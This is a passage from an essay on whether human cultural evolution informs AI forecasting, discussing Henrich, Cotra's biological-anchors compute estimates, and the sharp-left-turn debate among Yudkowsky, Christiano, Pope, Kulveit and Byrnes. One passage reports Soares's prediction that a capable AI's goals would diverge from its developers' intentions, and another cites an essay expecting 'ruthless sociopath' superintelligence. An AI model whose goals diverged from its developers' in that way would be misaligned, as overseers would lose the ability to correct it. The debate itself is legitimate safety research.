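Lean also removes a weakness of human culture by rejecting invalid proofs before anyone can copy them. It can't check whether a theorem matches what its author meant, so the agents checked one another's statements. In November, Martin (2026) reported in *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* that a team of 1,000 agents had reproduced the result with more general tools, including a shared database.

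### Henrich's doubts about machine populations

Patel argued to Henrich in 2025, before any of these teams existed, that AI should do extremely well if progress depends on how many minds can learn from one another. A child takes 18 years to teach, but a company can copy everything a model knows, run as many copies as its computers allow and let them all communicate. Compared with such a population, people today would look like the isolated Tasmanians. Henrich agreed that AI has great potential to expand the collective brain, but he had several worries and said he had no strong opinions about any of it.

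He worried most about uniformity. Wars, epidemics and bad weather constantly force human societies to try new things, and a population of similar machines might lack such shocks. If each of 100 agents has an independent 1% chance of solving a problem, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 63%, but it stays at 1% if they all think alike and succeed or fail together. The telephone experiments suggest that language models tend towards similar text. To prevent this, OpenAI instructed its agents to try different approaches, but the agents in a group still ran on the same model.

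Henrich also thought machines might miss useful accidents. Companies in Silicon Valley cite one another's patents more often when their employees visit the same coffee shops, and many inventions began when somebody copied something incorrectly. Developers can introduce some accidents deliberately. During training, AlphaGo Zero added random noise to its move probabilities so that it would occasionally try moves it would otherwise have ignored. This does little harm in Go, where a bad move can only lose a game. A chance meeting is harder to imitate because its value comes from two people knowing different things, but copies of one model know the same things until they have worked on different problems.

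Patel saw perfect copying as an advantage, since a company could reproduce its best team a thousand times. Henrich replied that a team that works well now may not suit conditions in ten years, though keeping many different versions could solve this. Cook's results give Henrich some support, because learners that had practised with a nearly perfect demonstrator explored too little. But the remedy in that experiment was to make the demonstrator less reliable.

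His last doubt concerned what people want and how they organise themselves. People care about inventing particular things, and he expected AI to remain, at some level, a tool for groups of people. Some of the most important human innovations have been institutions. Henrich believes that the medieval Church's rules on marriage broke up large kin groups in Europe and changed how societies there worked, without anyone planning it, and he wasn't sure an AI would have thought of it. Useful customs can emerge among machines in a simple game, as they did in the generous groups of Claude models. But a simulation can run many generations in an afternoon because its designers have already decided what counts as success, whereas the effects of a new marriage rule may take centuries to appear.

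## A compute forecast based on biology, and what culture does to it

A company must train a capable model before it can make as many copies as its computers allow. *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020) estimated how much computation that training might take. Ajeya Cotra was then an analyst at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation that wanted to know how soon to expect very powerful AI. TAI stands for transformative AI, software that would make the world economy grow ten times as fast, doubling in about two and a half years instead of 25. The term is slightly broader than AGI, because a system could have this effect and still lack some human skills.

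In the 1990s, Ray Kurzweil and others asked when a computer as powerful as a brain would become cheap, and predicted AGI between 2010 and 2030. In the interview *Forecasting Transformative AI* (Filan, 2021), Cotra said they had underestimated how much it would take to find a program that would make such a computer intelligent. For humans, evolution, childhood and culture all contributed to that search, so the estimate depends heavily on which of them the forecaster counts.

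### Counting the computation in brains

The *lifetime anchor* is an estimate that starts from the computation one brain does while growing up. A human brain has 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, the connections between neurons. Each fires about once a second, and Cotra takes each firing to be worth a few FLOP at most, which gives roughly 10¹⁵ FLOP a second. She allows 10⁹ seconds, or 32 years, for a person to reach peak productivity:

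10¹⁵ FLOP per second × 10⁹ seconds = 10²⁴ FLOP

This is a small number for AI. In 2019 DeepMind used about a tenth as much to train AlphaStar, which plays the video game StarCraft. Cotra therefore raised the estimate about a thousandfold, to 10²⁷, and admitted that the size of the increase was somewhat arbitrary. One reason was that models need far more data than people do. AlphaStar practised for the equivalent of 10,000 lifetimes. Another was that human technology usually takes much more energy to make than its natural counterpart. Babies may also be born with a rough grasp of faces, objects and language, which a model has to learn.

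She then gave less weight to amounts of computation that companies could already afford, because a company able to train such a profitable model would probably have done so. This raised the middle estimate to about 10²⁸. She still gave the lifetime anchor only 5% of the weight in her forecast.

The *evolution anchor* covers all the computation that animal nervous systems have done since the first neurons appeared some 600 million years ago. Much of it happened in tiny animals. About 10²¹ nematode worms are alive at any time, and if each worm's nervous system does 10,000 FLOP a second, together they do 10²⁵. All the people alive today manage about 7 × 10²⁴, and for most of history there were far fewer people or none. Cotra rounds the period to 10¹⁶ seconds:

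10¹⁶ seconds × 10²⁵ FLOP per second = 10⁴¹ FLOP

She gave this anchor a weight of 10%. She thought developers could probably do better than evolution, because its populations were far larger than an efficient search would need and animals often survived or died by luck. She estimated that AlphaStar's entire training took about as much computation as a hundredth of a second of evolution, yet AlphaStar could do much more than the first animals with neurons.

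She gave 65% of her weight to estimates between these two. They start from a model about ten times as powerful as a brain and extrapolate how much data it would need. They range from 10³¹ to 10³⁸ FLOP, depending on how long a model must act before anyone can tell whether it did well. She put another 10% on an estimate based on the size of the human genome, and left 10% for the possibility that even 10⁴¹ FLOP would not be enough. Karnofsky, in *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, agrees with most of the criticisms he has heard of the method but still finds it useful for setting limits on when such AI might arrive.

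### What the lifetime anchor takes for granted

Cotra doesn't discuss culture in Part 3 of the report, where she works out these figures. She comes closest when she considers ways to train a model with less compute. The model could learn to behave like human experts by imitating records of what they did, or people could reward behaviour that they know will bring benefits much later, as adults do when they praise a child for brushing her teeth. When she explains why people learn so efficiently, though, she credits natural selection over hundreds of millions of generations, which is much closer to the brainpower account than to the cultural one.

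Leaving culture out affects the two anchors differently. Someone born 50,000 years ago had about the same brain as people today, and by age 32 that brain had also done about 10²⁴ FLOP. That person could track animals and make tools but couldn't read, do algebra or write a program. The adult homesigners in Nicaragua had done more than half of this computation by their twenties without working out a general way to count. So 10²⁴ FLOP produces a modern adult only if parents, teachers and books supply the culture.

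Text gives a language model much of human knowledge with almost no computation. This makes the lifetime anchor more plausible than it would be for a machine that had to start without that knowledge. But text leaves out most of the demonstrations and corrections people learn from. The anchor is also based on humans, who are born with an ability to learn that evolution had to produce and that a new model lacks.

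### Working everything out again

Suppose there were no text, and developers had to make machines repeat all the thinking that produced human culture. This is only an illustration, but it helps to show how much the text might be worth. About 100 billion people have ever lived, according to Epoch AI's 2022 summary of Cotra's report. If every one of them had done a full lifetime's computation, the total would be

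10¹¹ people × 10²⁴ FLOP = 10³⁵ FLOP

The true figure is lower, because a large share of those people died in childhood. The rest used their brains mostly for seeing, moving and everyday tasks, and many of their discoveries had already been made elsewhere. But a machine that learned less efficiently than a brain would need more compute.

Even this generous total is only a millionth of the evolution anchor's 10⁴¹ FLOP. Nearly all the computation in that anchor happened before human culture existed, so a defender of the cultural account can't say that AGI needs much less than 10⁴¹ FLOP merely because machines can skip the centuries in which people built up their knowledge.

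Culture might lower the evolution anchor in another way, if pretraining on text also gives a model some of what humans are born with, such as expectations about how objects fall or what people want. Nobody has measured how large this effect is.

The cultural account also suggests that the important part of evolution may have been short. If apes already had most of the necessary machinery, one might count only the computation since the human and chimpanzee lines separated. Six or seven million years is about 2 × 10¹⁴ seconds. Assume that 100,000 of our ancestors were alive at any time, each with a brain as powerful as a modern one:

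2 × 10¹⁴ seconds × 10⁵ individuals × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second = 2 × 10³⁴ FLOP

The population figure is a guess, and the brain figure is too high for most of the period because early hominins had brains about a third the size of ours. The total is five million times smaller than the evolution anchor.

This sum covers everything that changed in our ancestors' brains after the split, whether it made them better copiers or better reasoners, so Pinker could accept it as easily as Boyd and Richerson could. But it requires a developer who already has the equivalent of an ape. An ape can see, climb, remember where food is, learn from its mistakes and keep track of its companions, and most of the 10⁴¹ FLOP came before any animal could do all this. In 2020 developers had nothing comparable. Based on brain size, Cotra expected the models of the time to be much less capable than mice and only somewhat more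 capable than bees. Today's models are far better than apes at mathematics but worse at handling objects, so it is hard to say how many of an ape's abilities they have, or how many they need.

### Computation in brains and the cost of a search

Both sums count what happened inside brains, but a developer needs to know how much work it takes to find a program that behaves intelligently, which can be a very different amount. The human genome holds about 750 megabytes. If about 1% of its letters differ from a chimpanzee's, the differences would fit into about 7.5 megabytes, and many of them probably have no effect. But a small change can be hard to find, just as an eight-digit code takes only a few bytes to write down but may take 100 million guesses to find.

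The evolution of humans may also have depended on luck. Any species that studies its own origins must have evolved, however unlikely that was, so its having happened once on Earth is little evidence of how often it would happen again. *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report* (Ahuja and Schmidt, 2024) lists this among the objections to the evolution anchor, with an effect of up to a millionfold. The same correction applies to the ape calculation. If only one in a million ape-like species would produce anything like humans, the expected compute rises from 2 × 10³⁴ to 2 × 10⁴⁰ FLOP, and most of the reduction disappears.

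Lin (2022) raises a more basic objection in *A review of the Bio Anchors report*. Evolution searched among possible animals, and at least one of them turned out to be intelligent. Nobody knows how to describe a set of computer programs that certainly includes an AGI and that a computer could search efficiently. Even 10⁴¹ FLOP won't be enough if developers search a set that doesn't include one.

Evolution also probably used far more computation than a good search needs. Pope (2023) points out in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* that animals take billions of learning steps during their lives, then die and lose the results. Only a slight change in the mix of inherited traits reaches the next generation. The evolution anchor counts all the computation used for this lost learning. A training run keeps the corrections it makes, and human culture preserves at least some of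 what each generation learns. I therefore expect a sensible search to need much less than 10⁴¹ FLOP, but I can't derive a firm number from any of these arguments.

Nuño Sempere raised a different problem in 2022. Neurons respond to their surroundings, so a simulation of evolution would also need to simulate an environment. Ahuja and Schmidt originally set out to measure how much compute this would add, but made little headway because the answer depends almost entirely on how detailed the environment must be. In their table of estimates, the total stays at 10⁴¹ FLOP with a simple environment, while simulating the whole Earth molecule by molecule would take 10⁶⁰.

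As a rough case between these extremes, suppose the simulated world is allotted 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP per second, a bit less than half of what the nervous systems use. That is almost 10¹² FLOP per second for every 10-by-10-metre square of the Earth's surface, which is enough for fairly detailed physics. But it is only 4,000 FLOP per second for each of 10²¹ worms, which is very little for simulating everything a worm touches and smells.

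Text largely avoids this difficulty, because its writers have already dealt with the world and supplying the next sentence takes almost no computation. But the objection is serious for any attempt to develop human culture again from scratch. The 10³⁵ FLOP cover only the computation in people's brains. A simulated cook could learn to soak cassava only if the simulation included cyanide and its slow effects on the body, and a simulated bowyer would need wood that bends and breaks like real wood.

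Ahuja and Schmidt then used energy to look for an upper limit. Ege Erdil had estimated that the sunlight reaching the Earth could support 10⁴⁵ FLOP at the best efficiency physics allows. Ahuja and Schmidt instead used the efficiency of the human brain, which gave 6 × 10⁴⁰ FLOP, and then that of the whole human body, which gave 2 × 10⁴⁰. They prefer the lower figure, which is a fifth of Cotra's.

The new limit, near 10⁴⁰ FLOP, is less secure than it looks because it leaves out almost all of the energy in the sunlight that reaches the Earth. The Earth receives about 1.7 × 10¹⁷ watts of sunlight, and a brain that does 10¹⁵ FLOP a second on 20 watts gets 5 × 10¹³ FLOP from each joule. Over 10¹⁶ seconds, all that sunlight would support nearly 10⁴⁷ FLOP. The choice of how much energy to leave out affects the limit far more than the difference between a brain and a body. Like Cotra's figure, the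 limit also doesn't measure how hard the search would be for somebody using other methods.

### Is a computer a thousand times worse than a brain?

Byrnes (2021) defends the lifetime anchor in *Brain-inspired AGI and the "lifetime anchor"*. He asks what would follow if human intelligence came from a learning method fundamentally different from today's neural networks and researchers eventually worked it out. He doesn't fully believe these assumptions but thinks they deserve an answer.

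Under them, he argues, Cotra's thousandfold increase counts the same inefficiency twice, because 10¹⁵ FLOP a second is already the speed a computer would need to do a brain's work. Byrnes uses electricity as an example. A brain runs on about 20 watts, and a computer simulating one might use 200 kilowatts, or 10,000 times as much. Multiplying the 200 kilowatts by another thousand because human technology is generally less efficient than nature would make no sense, since that figure already includes the inefficiency.

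Byrnes thinks the factor should even be below one. A laptop can multiply two numbers almost instantly, but it takes far longer if it has to simulate every transistor in a pocket calculator doing the multiplication. Similarly, one line of code could replace a circuit of 30 neurons that produces a steady rhythm. He considers it plausible (a chance above 25%) that training would cost less than $10 million once researchers understood the brain's method.

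The argument about double counting is convincing for the hardware. But Cotra's increase was also meant to cover how much more experience a model needs than a person, and Byrnes removes that difference by assuming a method that learns as efficiently as a brain. Nobody has found such a method, and the models in the BabyLM competition still fall well short of children in everyday knowledge. His scenario also relies on culture, because he expects developers to train the system on books, videos and virtual worlds. His low estimate is therefore for a system that doesn't have to discover human knowledge for itself.

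### How much experience fits into text

A rough estimate from an online forum compares culture with experience in bits. If the senses deliver a million bits a second, a person takes in about 10¹⁵ bits over 10⁹ seconds, and everyone who has ever lived took in about 10²⁶. The estimate puts accumulated written knowledge at only 10¹² bits, or one bit for every 100 trillion bits of experience. One person might read 10¹⁰ bits of it.

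The figure for written knowledge looks low, since Llama 3's 15 trillion training tokens come to 1.5 × 10¹⁴ bits at ten bits each, though much of that text is repetitive. The figure for experience is also misleading, because one moment of sight is nearly the same as the next, so most of the bits add nothing new. Still, the comparison shows why a reader can learn in an afternoon what took many people years to find out. It doesn't measure how much the written record leaves out, such as the meals that made people ill before anyone had a safe recipe for cassava.

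### The forecast six years later

Companies no longer publish the size of every training run, but we can roughly estimate the current scale from older figures. Google's PaLM took 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP in 2022, according to Epoch AI. The compute used in the largest runs has grown about 3.6-fold a year. Extrapolating from PaLM, or from GPT-3 two years earlier, gives between 2 × 10²⁶ and 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP for 2026.

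| | FLOP |
|---|---|
| AlphaStar (2019) | 10²³ |
| One brain up to age 32 | 10²⁴ |
| PaLM (2022) | 2.5 × 10²⁴ |
| Largest Llama 3 model (2024) | 4 × 10²⁵ |
| Largest runs of 2026, extrapolated | 2 to 4 × 10²⁶ |
| Lifetime anchor after the thousandfold increase | 10²⁷ |
| Human ancestors since the split from chimpanzees | 2 × 10³⁴ |
| Everyone who has ever lived | 10³⁵ |
| All nervous systems since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ |

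The largest models have thus been trained with a few hundred times as much computation as a human brain performs by age 32. Repeating all of human thought would take several hundred million training runs of that size.

Cotra expected transformative AI around 2050, which now seems late to many forecasters. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Alexander (2026) attributes the error mainly to *algorithmic progress*, improvements in method that let a model reach the same ability with less computation. He draws on John Crox's 2025 comparison of the forecast with Epoch AI's data. Cotra had expected methods to become about 1.3 times as efficient each year, but they became 3 times as efficient. She had expected computing power and methods together to produce 3.6-fold growth a year, but the actual figure was 10.7. Methods account for a factor of about 2.3 in this threefold shortfall, and computing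 power for about 1.3. Over six years, the shortfall compounds to roughly 700-fold.

Cotra's estimate of algorithmic progress came mostly from one study of programs that recognise images. The computation needed to match a well-known 2012 program halved about every 16 months between 2012 and 2019. She assumed slower progress for transformative AI, because researchers couldn't work directly on a task that no model could yet do. Alexander cites later research in which progress was much faster on hard tasks than on easy ones, where researchers had already found most of the improvements. Cotra had acknowledged spending less time on this part than on any other. Tom Davidson's later version of her model gives a date of about 2030 with Epoch AI's figures.

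Some of this progress may be cultural. If developers choose better training text or add clearly worked solutions, a model can reach the same ability with less computation even if its learning method hasn't changed. A measure of algorithmic progress that compares only computation and results will count the better text as a better learning method.

The anchors contributed much less to the error. Alexander finds that the highest and lowest roughly cancel out, and that the forecast hardly changes using only the estimate for a brain-sized model that learns from tasks lasting hours or days. (He gives the evolution anchor as 10⁴⁵ FLOP, but Cotra's figure is 10⁴¹.) He also doubts that AGI must learn from tasks lasting years, as the 10³⁸ estimate assumes, since people can divide most long projects into shorter pieces. The cultural account helps explain why this works. A project can outlast everyone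 who started it if they leave notes, plans and finished parts for their successors.

None of this proves that the anchors were right. They estimate how much computation transformative AI would need with 2020 methods, and by that measure the largest training runs of 2026 are equivalent to about 10²⁹ FLOP. That exceeds the middle lifetime estimate of 10²⁸, yet the world economy isn't doubling every two and a half years. Either the estimate was too low or the economic effects take time to appear. But models trained at this scale have solved mathematical problems that specialists had failed to solve for decades, with several hundred trillion times less computation than the evolution anchor, so such work evidently doesn't require anything like 10⁴¹ FLOP. The reduction could come from a better search than natural selection, from abilities passed on through text, or from leaving out things animals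 need that mathematics doesn't require. The results don't distinguish between these explanations.

The choice of anchor also changes the date less than one might expect from the size of the numbers. At 10.7-fold growth a year, each factor of ten takes about one year. Replacing the evolution anchor with the ape sum of 2 × 10³⁴ FLOP, which is about five million times smaller, would bring that anchor's date forward by six or seven years, compared with about twelve at the growth Cotra expected. She gave the evolution anchor a weight of only 10%, so the combined forecast would move much less. Growth must slow when companies can no longer multiply their spending, and the same factor of five million could then take several decades.

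## Does the human story predict a sudden jump in AI?

Forecasts like Cotra's assume that AI ability grows gradually as training runs get larger. Some researchers expect a jump instead, and their main precedent is human evolution. Humans share nearly all their DNA with chimpanzees, yet only humans have reached the Moon. They reason that if a modest change to an ape's brain could make that possible, a modest change to an AI might also make it enormously more capable.

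In 2022 Nate Soares, then head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, named this jump the *sharp left turn*. He expects some team to build an AI that masters physics, bioengineering and psychology without special training in its most impressive skills, much as people built Moon rockets without natural selection for rocket engineering. He also expects the AI's goals to diverge from its developers' intentions at the same time. His prediction about ability depends more than his prediction about goals on whether culture or brainpower put humans ahead.

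### The dispute from 2008 to 2021

The economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the institute Soares later ran, debated the idea on a blog in 2008. Yudkowsky thought a program that could redesign itself might go from unremarkable to overwhelmingly powerful within a single project, citing how little human brains differ from chimpanzee brains. Hanson answered that humans pulled ahead because they could share innovations, and that progress since then had come from many small ones. He expected growth to speed up abruptly, as it had with farming and industry, but across a whole economy rather than within one project.

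François Chollet, an AI researcher then at Google, made a similar argument from culture in a 2017 essay. He argued that most of our intelligence lies outside our brains, in language, books and institutions, so one very good brain can't improve itself explosively. Yudkowsky replied that the human brain outperforms other primate brains in an extremely wide range of settings, including the Moon, for which natural selection never prepared it. *Limits to Learning*, an essay that applies Henrich's ideas to AI, gives a cultural explanation of the Moon example. The astronauts had trained exhaustively in simulators and experimental vehicles, and the engineers had enough money to keep building rockets that failed until they learned to build ones that worked. Both replies have some force, since the astronauts relied on this training and engineering, but a chimpanzee given the same simulators would not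 have learned to fly to the Moon.

In 2021 Yudkowsky debated Paul Christiano, who ran a small research group on AI safety. Christiano argued that before anyone trains a really powerful AI, somebody will train a slightly worse one, so large changes will follow smaller ones. Yudkowsky replied that evolution had also produced *Homo erectus*, a slightly worse human, before it produced us. A commenter compared the timing with that of AI research. Life appeared about 3.77 billion years ago and *Homo erectus* about 2 million years ago, so the time since *Homo erectus* is about 0.05% of the history of evolution. The same share of the 65 years since AI research began is between twelve and thirteen days.

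The calculation assumes that evolution was selecting for the ability to build a civilisation all along. Christiano had already explained in 2018 why this is doubtful. Natural selection favoured apes that left more offspring, regardless of their skill with technology, while AI developers try to make every version more useful than the last. An ability that is not being selected for can stay low for a very long time, then rise quickly once selection starts to favour it.

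### Learning that dies with the learner

Pope offers a more specific explanation of the human jump in his 2023 essay, and argues that its cause is missing from AI development. He starts from the learning that other animals lose at death and that human culture partly saves. To estimate how much difference this makes, he assumes that a brain makes two small updates a second and that a generation lasts 20 years:

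2 updates per second × 20 years × 3.15 × 10⁷ seconds per year ≈ 1.26 × 10⁹ updates

Natural selection updates the genes once per generation. If culture keeps only one part in 10,000 of what a person learns, it still gains about 126,000 updates for each genetic one, which Pope rounds to 100,000. On his account, brains had been improving smoothly for a long time without much effect, because each generation's learning was lost. Once people could pass some of it on, they could build on a learning process that was already far faster than evolution.

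AI developers don't waste as much learning as evolution does. To copy evolution, they would have to train a model for billions of steps, delete it, make one slight change to the design and start again. Instead, they put most of their compute into training one large model. Even the preparatory experiments take little compute. OpenAI predicted some aspects of GPT-4's performance from models that used 1,000 to 10,000 times less compute.

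Companies do usually start each new model from random numbers, so what the old model learned is lost, somewhat as a person's knowledge is lost at death. Pope replies that each leading model uses so much more compute than its predecessor that reusing the old work would gain little. If each model uses ten times as much compute as the last, all the earlier models together used 1/10 + 1/100 + 1/1,000 and so on, or about 11% of what the new one uses. Saving that much would be useful, but it is far smaller than the hidden factor of a billion that Pope sees in human evolution.

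He compares evolution to a car company whose cars explode because it uses landmines as hubcaps. Other car makers have no reason to expect their cars to explode too. He still thinks AI could advance very fast, either because AI systems speed up AI research or because they gather useful new data much faster than scientists can. He expects either process to be less abrupt than the human jump and easier to study as it happens.

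A reader of the essay objected that humans have had at least two jumps. People had been passing on knowledge for many thousands of years when farming began, and complex agricultural societies then pulled far ahead of other human groups. Pope's explanation fits the earlier jump much better. The cultural account can explain the later jump by larger populations and, eventually, writing, both of which help a society keep more of what its members learn. But then learning lost at death was only one of several bottlenecks, and another that nobody has noticed could still hold AI back.

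### Are brain updates and generations comparable?

Pope's ratio compares two different things. One brain update may record only where somebody left a cup, while one generation of natural selection reflects how thousands of lives turned out. Selection can also change the brain that does the learning, which teaching can't do. Pope thinks a brain update probably gathers more information than a genetic one, but he doesn't measure either. Most of what people learn also repeats what others already know. For example, another thousand children learning to walk adds nothing to culture.

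The share of learning that culture keeps is a guess too, and the result depends on it directly.

| Share of a person's learning that culture keeps | Cultural updates per genetic update |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 126,000 |
| 1 in 1 million | 1,260 |
| 1 in 100 million | 13 |
| 1 in 1 billion | about 1 |

For most of the past, the share of *new* knowledge that lasted must have been near or below the bottom of this table. Hand axes changed fairly little for more than a million years, or over 50,000 generations, even though their makers almost certainly learned from one another.

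Counting bits is another way to compare the two processes. Humans and chimpanzees differ by about 7.5 megabytes of DNA, or 6 × 10⁷ bits. Over the 325,000 generations since the split, that averages fewer than 200 bits a generation, and many of the changes have no effect. The forum estimate for all written knowledge is 10¹² bits. Over the 15,000 generations since our species appeared, that averages about 70 million bits a generation, some 360,000 times the genetic figure.

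This is close to Pope's ratio, though partly by luck. People wrote nearly all of that text in the last few centuries, when there were hundreds of millions and then billions of them. A band of foragers 100,000 years ago added far less to human culture. Pope is probably right that culture can outpace genes by an enormous factor, but the factor seems to have been small for most of human history and to have grown with populations and records. The rise of humans was sudden by the standards of evolution, but until quite recently hardly anything changed within a person's lifetime.

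### Did other animals really lose everything?

Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, thinks Pope's history is somewhere between speculative and wrong. Animals have many ways to pass on what they have gained without changing their genes. They teach their young, let them imitate, give them useful microbes, influence them before birth through hormones, and leave them improved surroundings, such as a beaver's dam. Since so many of these channels evolved, Kulveit doubts that a huge benefit of exactly this kind went unused.

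He also points to mirror neurons, which fire both when a monkey acts and when it sees another do the same thing. They make up about 10% of the neurons in two regions of the monkey brain, which he thinks is plenty for imitation. This is his weakest evidence, because monkeys have these neurons but rarely imitate. But the chimpanzees and bumblebees that learned to open boxes from trained companions support his point that other animals can pass on what they learn.

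Kulveit suggests that the decisive event may have been the start of cultural evolution itself. Ideas spread from brain to brain somewhat like infections. An idea dies out if each person who has it passes it to fewer than one other on average, but above that threshold it spreads and can change as it goes. He imagines a world in which repeating one particular string of 128 bits lets our ancestors cast a spell that makes them much fitter. They might have gone a million years with more than enough ability to copy the string before anybody stumbled on it. Kulveit offers this as a hypothetical example of how a jump could have had causes quite different from Pope's, and he thinks we know too little to rule out a similar jump in AI.

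Pope answered that the animal channels were full. An animal that learns from its mother starts life ahead of one that doesn't, but its own young start no further ahead than it did. A small model shows how this can happen. Suppose each generation keeps a share r of what the last one knew and adds 10 units of its own. Knowledge K stops growing when

K = rK + 10, which gives K = 10 / (1 − r)

| Share kept (r) | Where knowledge levels off |
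|---|---|
| 0% | 10 |
| 50% | 20 |
| 90% | 100 |
| 99% | 1,000 |
| 100% | never |

An animal that keeps 50% of its culture from one generation to the next passes on a good deal, as Kulveit says, but its culture soon stops growing, as Pope says. Improving copying from 90% to 99% raises the limit on culture tenfold, so a fairly small change in an ability can have a very large effect. But even at 99%, a population that starts with nothing needs about 100 generations, or about 2,000 years for humans, to get 63% of the way to its limit.

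The model can't explain why our ancestors began to keep more knowledge. Language, better imitation, larger groups and the ability to plan in nested steps are all still candidates, and Kulveit is right that nobody has settled the question. Pope concludes that evolution is no evidence about how fast AI will advance if we understand what caused the human jump and AI development lacks that cause. Kulveit's objection undermines the first condition, which leaves the human case as weak evidence that a jump in AI can happen, but it doesn't show that one is likely.

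### What AI systems still forget

Kulveit also questions the other condition. He suggests explaining something new to GPT-4, then opening a new chat to see whether the information carries over. It doesn't, because a conversation doesn't change the model's weights, whereas a year in a new job changes a person's brain. So AI does lose what it learns while people use a finished model, a loss that Pope's comparison leaves out.

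Researchers call the missing ability *continual learning*, and they disagree about how much it matters. According to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, Patel has called its absence a "huge huge problem" that would take more than a few years to solve, and OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever agreed. Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, thought the problem might be easier than it looked. His colleague Sholto Douglas predicted a satisfying solution in 2026.

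Even if developers solved this problem, AI probably wouldn't make the jump that Pope rules out. By Pope's estimate, brains made a billion updates for each genetic one, so there was a vast amount of learning to save. If AI companies use about as much computation to run their models as to train them, saving everything the models could learn in use would roughly double the computation that goes into learning. The benefit could be more than double, because a model in use encounters problems and mistakes that no training text contains. But learning from use would have to be extraordinarily better than learning from training text to make up the difference between a doubling and a factor of a billion.

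AI agents also have a partial substitute. They can write things down, as the Claude agents did in their shared record for Fermat's Last Theorem. That record came from ordinary engineering and required no new kind of model.

### Faster and slower futures from the same evidence

One forum writer decided in 2019 that a jump in AI had become more plausible, based on Muthukrishna and Henrich's simulations. In those simulations, a species needs fairly good individual learners before social learning and larger brains can drive each other upward. The writer thought AI was still stuck at the first stage, and that once machines were good enough at learning alone, methods for learning from others would push their abilities up very fast. The path would differ a little if Heyes is right that people build social learning out of general abilities, but the writer still expected a threshold.

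Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, drew nearly the opposite lesson from the same model. Our ancestors needed social learning because large brains used a lot of energy and because people eventually died. An AI doesn't age, and he expected the cost of a larger model to rise only in proportion to its size. In principle, then, developers could concentrate on individual learning and let one system keep everything it learned. Shah still expected AI to learn from people in practice, since human knowledge was already available.

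Language models first became excellent social learners through pretraining, and developers then added much more individual learning through reinforcement learning. Neither the forum writer's account nor Shah's argument from principle matches this order. Rapid gains did follow in 2026, at least in mathematics.

The ability behind this apparent threshold may have grown smoothly. If a proof takes 50 steps and a model gets each right 90% of the time, it will complete the whole proof about once in 200 attempts. At 95% per step it succeeds about once in 13 attempts, and at 99% about three times in five. Models could therefore solve many famous problems within a few months even if they improved no faster than in earlier years. Anyone who predicts or denies a jump has to say whether they mean a jump in ability or in what that ability can achieve.

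Other readers of Henrich expect slower AI progress than Yudkowsky does. *Limits to Learning* argues that a single mind, however clever, can't get far beyond the culture it grew up in, because finding useful ideas requires testing many bad ones against the world. It illustrates this with a choice between an IQ of 200 and immediate access to the next fifty years of research papers. It treats AlphaGo Zero as an exception, because few activities allow unlimited practice. A related argument is that culture caused a jump because animals had almost none. Language models can already absorb human culture, so absorbing it a little better shouldn't cause another jump.

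The point about data holds up well wherever progress depends on slow experiments. But the essay overstates its case when it calls the difference in individual intelligence between humans and chimpanzees "small to none", because the toddlers' results were close to the chimpanzees' only at one age and only on some tasks. The essay's comparison with a lone genius also fits AI poorly, since OpenAI could put 10,000 agents on one problem. And mathematics requires few experiments, so a lack of new observations did little to slow the models in that field.

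### Could a machine build a civilisation from nothing?

Byrnes (2025), in *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse*, agrees with Pope that evolution is a poor model of AI training, but thinks Pope's explanation leaves out most of what makes culture grow. Pope describes how people pass ideas on, but they also have to select the good ones and keep building on them. Byrnes gives the example of mathematicians locked in a building for a month with pens and paper. They come out knowing more mathematics, although nobody gave them new data, because they can tell which ideas make sense.

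He calls this ability *discernment*. Programs that play games or write proofs can manage without it because their work can be checked against the game's rules or with a proof checker, but law, economics and running a business have no such check. Byrnes also disputes that the human jump was a one-time event. He imagines a designer who made humans 100,000 years ago and comes back to find ice cream, video games and rockets. He expects that if she left for another 100,000 years, she would be even more surprised when she returned, because people would have kept inventing.

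*Foom & Doom 1* (Byrnes, 2025) uses the human story to forecast a sudden jump in AI. One brain design, with little evolution since the chimpanzee split, produced farming, science and computers. Byrnes concludes that the brain uses a fairly simple learning method that nobody has discovered and that language models lack. Deaf children in Nicaragua created a grammatical language that no one had taught them, whereas a language model trained without grammatical text would never produce grammar. He thinks a machine that used the brain's method could train on something like a single gaming graphics card. He expects developers to take no more than two years to get from early versions that are clearly relevant to AGI to systems far beyond human ability.

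*Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (Byrnes, 2026), where ASI stands for artificial superintelligence, makes the same contrast. In the discussion below it, Byrnes proposes a test that involves sealing millions of language models in a data centre with a virtual world and opening the data centre after the equivalent of thousands of years. He is confident that the models would not have made the kind of scientific and technological progress that humans made from scratch.

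Some of Byrnes's claims about AI were out of date by the end of 2026. In January 2025 he wrote that AI had not yet proved any long-standing conjecture by itself. That June he used the Riemann hypothesis as an example of a problem that might have a simple solution nobody had found. Alpöge proved the hypothesis with Claude models 17 months later. Byrnes had also expected language models to hit a ceiling at existing human knowledge and remain research tools, in the same category as search engines, but in mathematics they passed that ceiling.

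To find proofs in mathematics, the models must have had some sense of which ideas were promising before a checker saw them, which is much of what Byrnes means by discernment. He could reply that he had already granted machines an outside judge in mathematics, but a checker can only accept or reject a finished proof. If each of 50 steps offers just ten choices, there are 10⁵⁰ possible sequences, too many for any program to submit. It is less clear whether the models have this discernment in fields without a checker. The weak results in Epoch AI's test of inventing a training method suggest that they have less of it there.

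Nobody has run anything close to the sealed data centre, so it remains a fair challenge. The Navier–Stokes agents had a stored copy of the internet, and the Fermat agents were following a proof that people had already found. A commenter on Byrnes's 2026 essay asked whether clever adults who forgot everything after an hour, but could read and write, might still invent a great deal by keeping careful notes. Byrnes thinks something has to decide which notes to keep, or errors will pile up. When chains of models rewrote one another's stories and nothing tested the results, the texts drifted, which gives his view some support.

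But the test is also harder than the one humans passed. Humans could learn from hunger, weather and other people when an idea failed, and they took some 300,000 years. The first humans also inherited stone tools and probably fire from earlier species. The Nicaraguan children had one another to talk to and brought gestures from home, while a network that only predicts text doesn't have to communicate with anyone. When researchers reward small networks for cooperating, the networks do develop simple signals, though usually without much grammar.

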